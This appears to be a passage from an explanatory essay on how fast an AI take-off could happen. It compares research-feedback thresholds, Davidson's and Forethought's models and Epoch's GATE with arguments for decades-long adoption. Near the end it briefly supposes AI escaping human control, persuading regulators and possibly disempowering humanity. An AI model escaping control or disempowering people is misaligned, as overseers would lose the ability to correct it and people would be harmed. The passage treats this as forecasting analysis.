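1 × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) > 1

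gain in research effort per ECI point > 0.15

So each point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

They then compare this with the past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude now makes them four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a twelvefold rise over the same 16 points. The true figure is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If staff were only twice as productive, it would be about 4%.

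The conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity, which is another way of measuring r. Using Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 8%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The calculation also averages over more than a year in which AI's usefulness grew quickly, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

Two of the paper's contributors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading of their numbers, because the feedback was probably not self-sustaining on average up to mid-2026, but it was within about a factor of two of the threshold and getting stronger.

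### Models that give a duration

Davidson's 2023 model is the best-known attempt to calculate how long a take-off would last. It builds on Cotra's biological anchors and on Davidson's estimate that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. It adds two kinds of feedback. Companies invest more as AI becomes more valuable, and AI takes over part of the research on software and chips. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, Davidson expects it to have automated 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

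Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during take-off, and might grow a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years to close at the first rate and two years at the second. In his simulations, help from AI makes the take-off about 2.5 times as short as it would otherwise be. His overall probabilities, which assume that AGI arrives by 2100, were:

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Davidson's main estimate | If AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ |
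|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | Not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

These are Davidson's personal judgements, informed by the model, and he calls them "not robust". The 10,000-fold gap is the weakest part. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling a model's size takes about ten times the compute, which suggests a much smaller gap. But machines may have taken over more than 80% of the mental tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing all of them. The last column matters more now than it did in 2023, because Crox's update put the training requirement at 2 × 10³² FLOP.

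Forethought's later simulation is narrower, starting when AI has taken over all AI research and holding the number of chips fixed. Its central estimates were a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. The results depend on how far software can improve before it reaches a physical limit, and the researchers based their guess about this on interviews. Davidson, who worked on the simulation, later accepted a reader's criticism that the range for this guess should be much wider, which would make very large intelligence explosions more likely.

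Software is also only one of the feedback loops. AI could design better chips or help build more chip factories. In a separate analysis, Forethought gave the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops have better odds but are slower, because they involve building things.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Progress in one field raises productivity in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Loops too weak to cause an explosion separately can cause one together. In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and economic loops totalling 0.4 would pass the threshold of 1. In the simulation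 by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment in chips and research gives AI more effective compute, which lets it automate more tasks. This raises output, which allows more investment. The model includes the cost of expanding factories quickly, limits on energy, and resources in fixed supply, such as land. It leaves out data shortages and the appearance of new kinds of work. It also assumes that a single planner invests in whatever is best for everyone in the long run. Real investors are less sure that AI will pay off, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation.

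| Model | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI gradually automates research and the economy; a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute | Even chance of going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under 3 years |
| Forethought's simulation | AI does all AI research from the start; no extra chips | 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in under 1 year |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | AI does all software research and 5% of other work; research fields and the economy reinforce one another | Singularity within 6 years |
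| GATE | A planner invests for the long run; expansion is costly and some resources are fixed | Growth and automation over time, for whatever assumptions the user enters |

The results can't simply be averaged, because they cover different periods. Davidson's three years include the time when people still do most of the research, while Forethought's one year begins after that. The six-year estimate ends at a singularity, which can't literally happen. All the results also depend on the assumption that ideas get harder to find at a rate we can estimate from the past, so their agreement that a take-off would probably last years, not decades, is weaker evidence than it looks.

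### The case for decades

Many people who accept that AI will keep improving still expect its effects to take decades. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues this by separating how fast models improve from how fast they change society. AI already helps to filter data, write code and set up experiments, so the models will get better. But their effects depend on deployment and adoption, and the essay argues that better AI will probably do less to remove the barriers to both than people often assume.

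Computers and the internet took decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

Physical and political obstacles could also slow AI itself. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. And if AI doesn't raise economic growth soon, companies may be unable to keep increasing their spending on it. Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, and adds that people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

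Davidson agrees with much of this. If people keep control of AI, he expects them to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. He expects AI to become capable of that work in about three years, but workers will resist being replaced and governments will be cautious about handing over decisions.

He also gives reasons why the delay might be shorter. An AI company needs no customers or permits to use AI in its own research, so slow adoption elsewhere would have little effect on the feedback loop as long as investors kept funding the company. A company might use its best models only for research until they were far better than people, then release them everywhere at once. Such models might be good at persuading regulators, or at finding ways round a shortage of workers or materials. If AI escaped human control, its spread wouldn't depend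 on anyone choosing to adopt it.

The case for slow adoption is therefore strong for the economy as a whole but much weaker for AI research. Offices and hospitals could change slowly while a few companies went from ordinary AI to superintelligence. In 2023 Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, about 3% of output.
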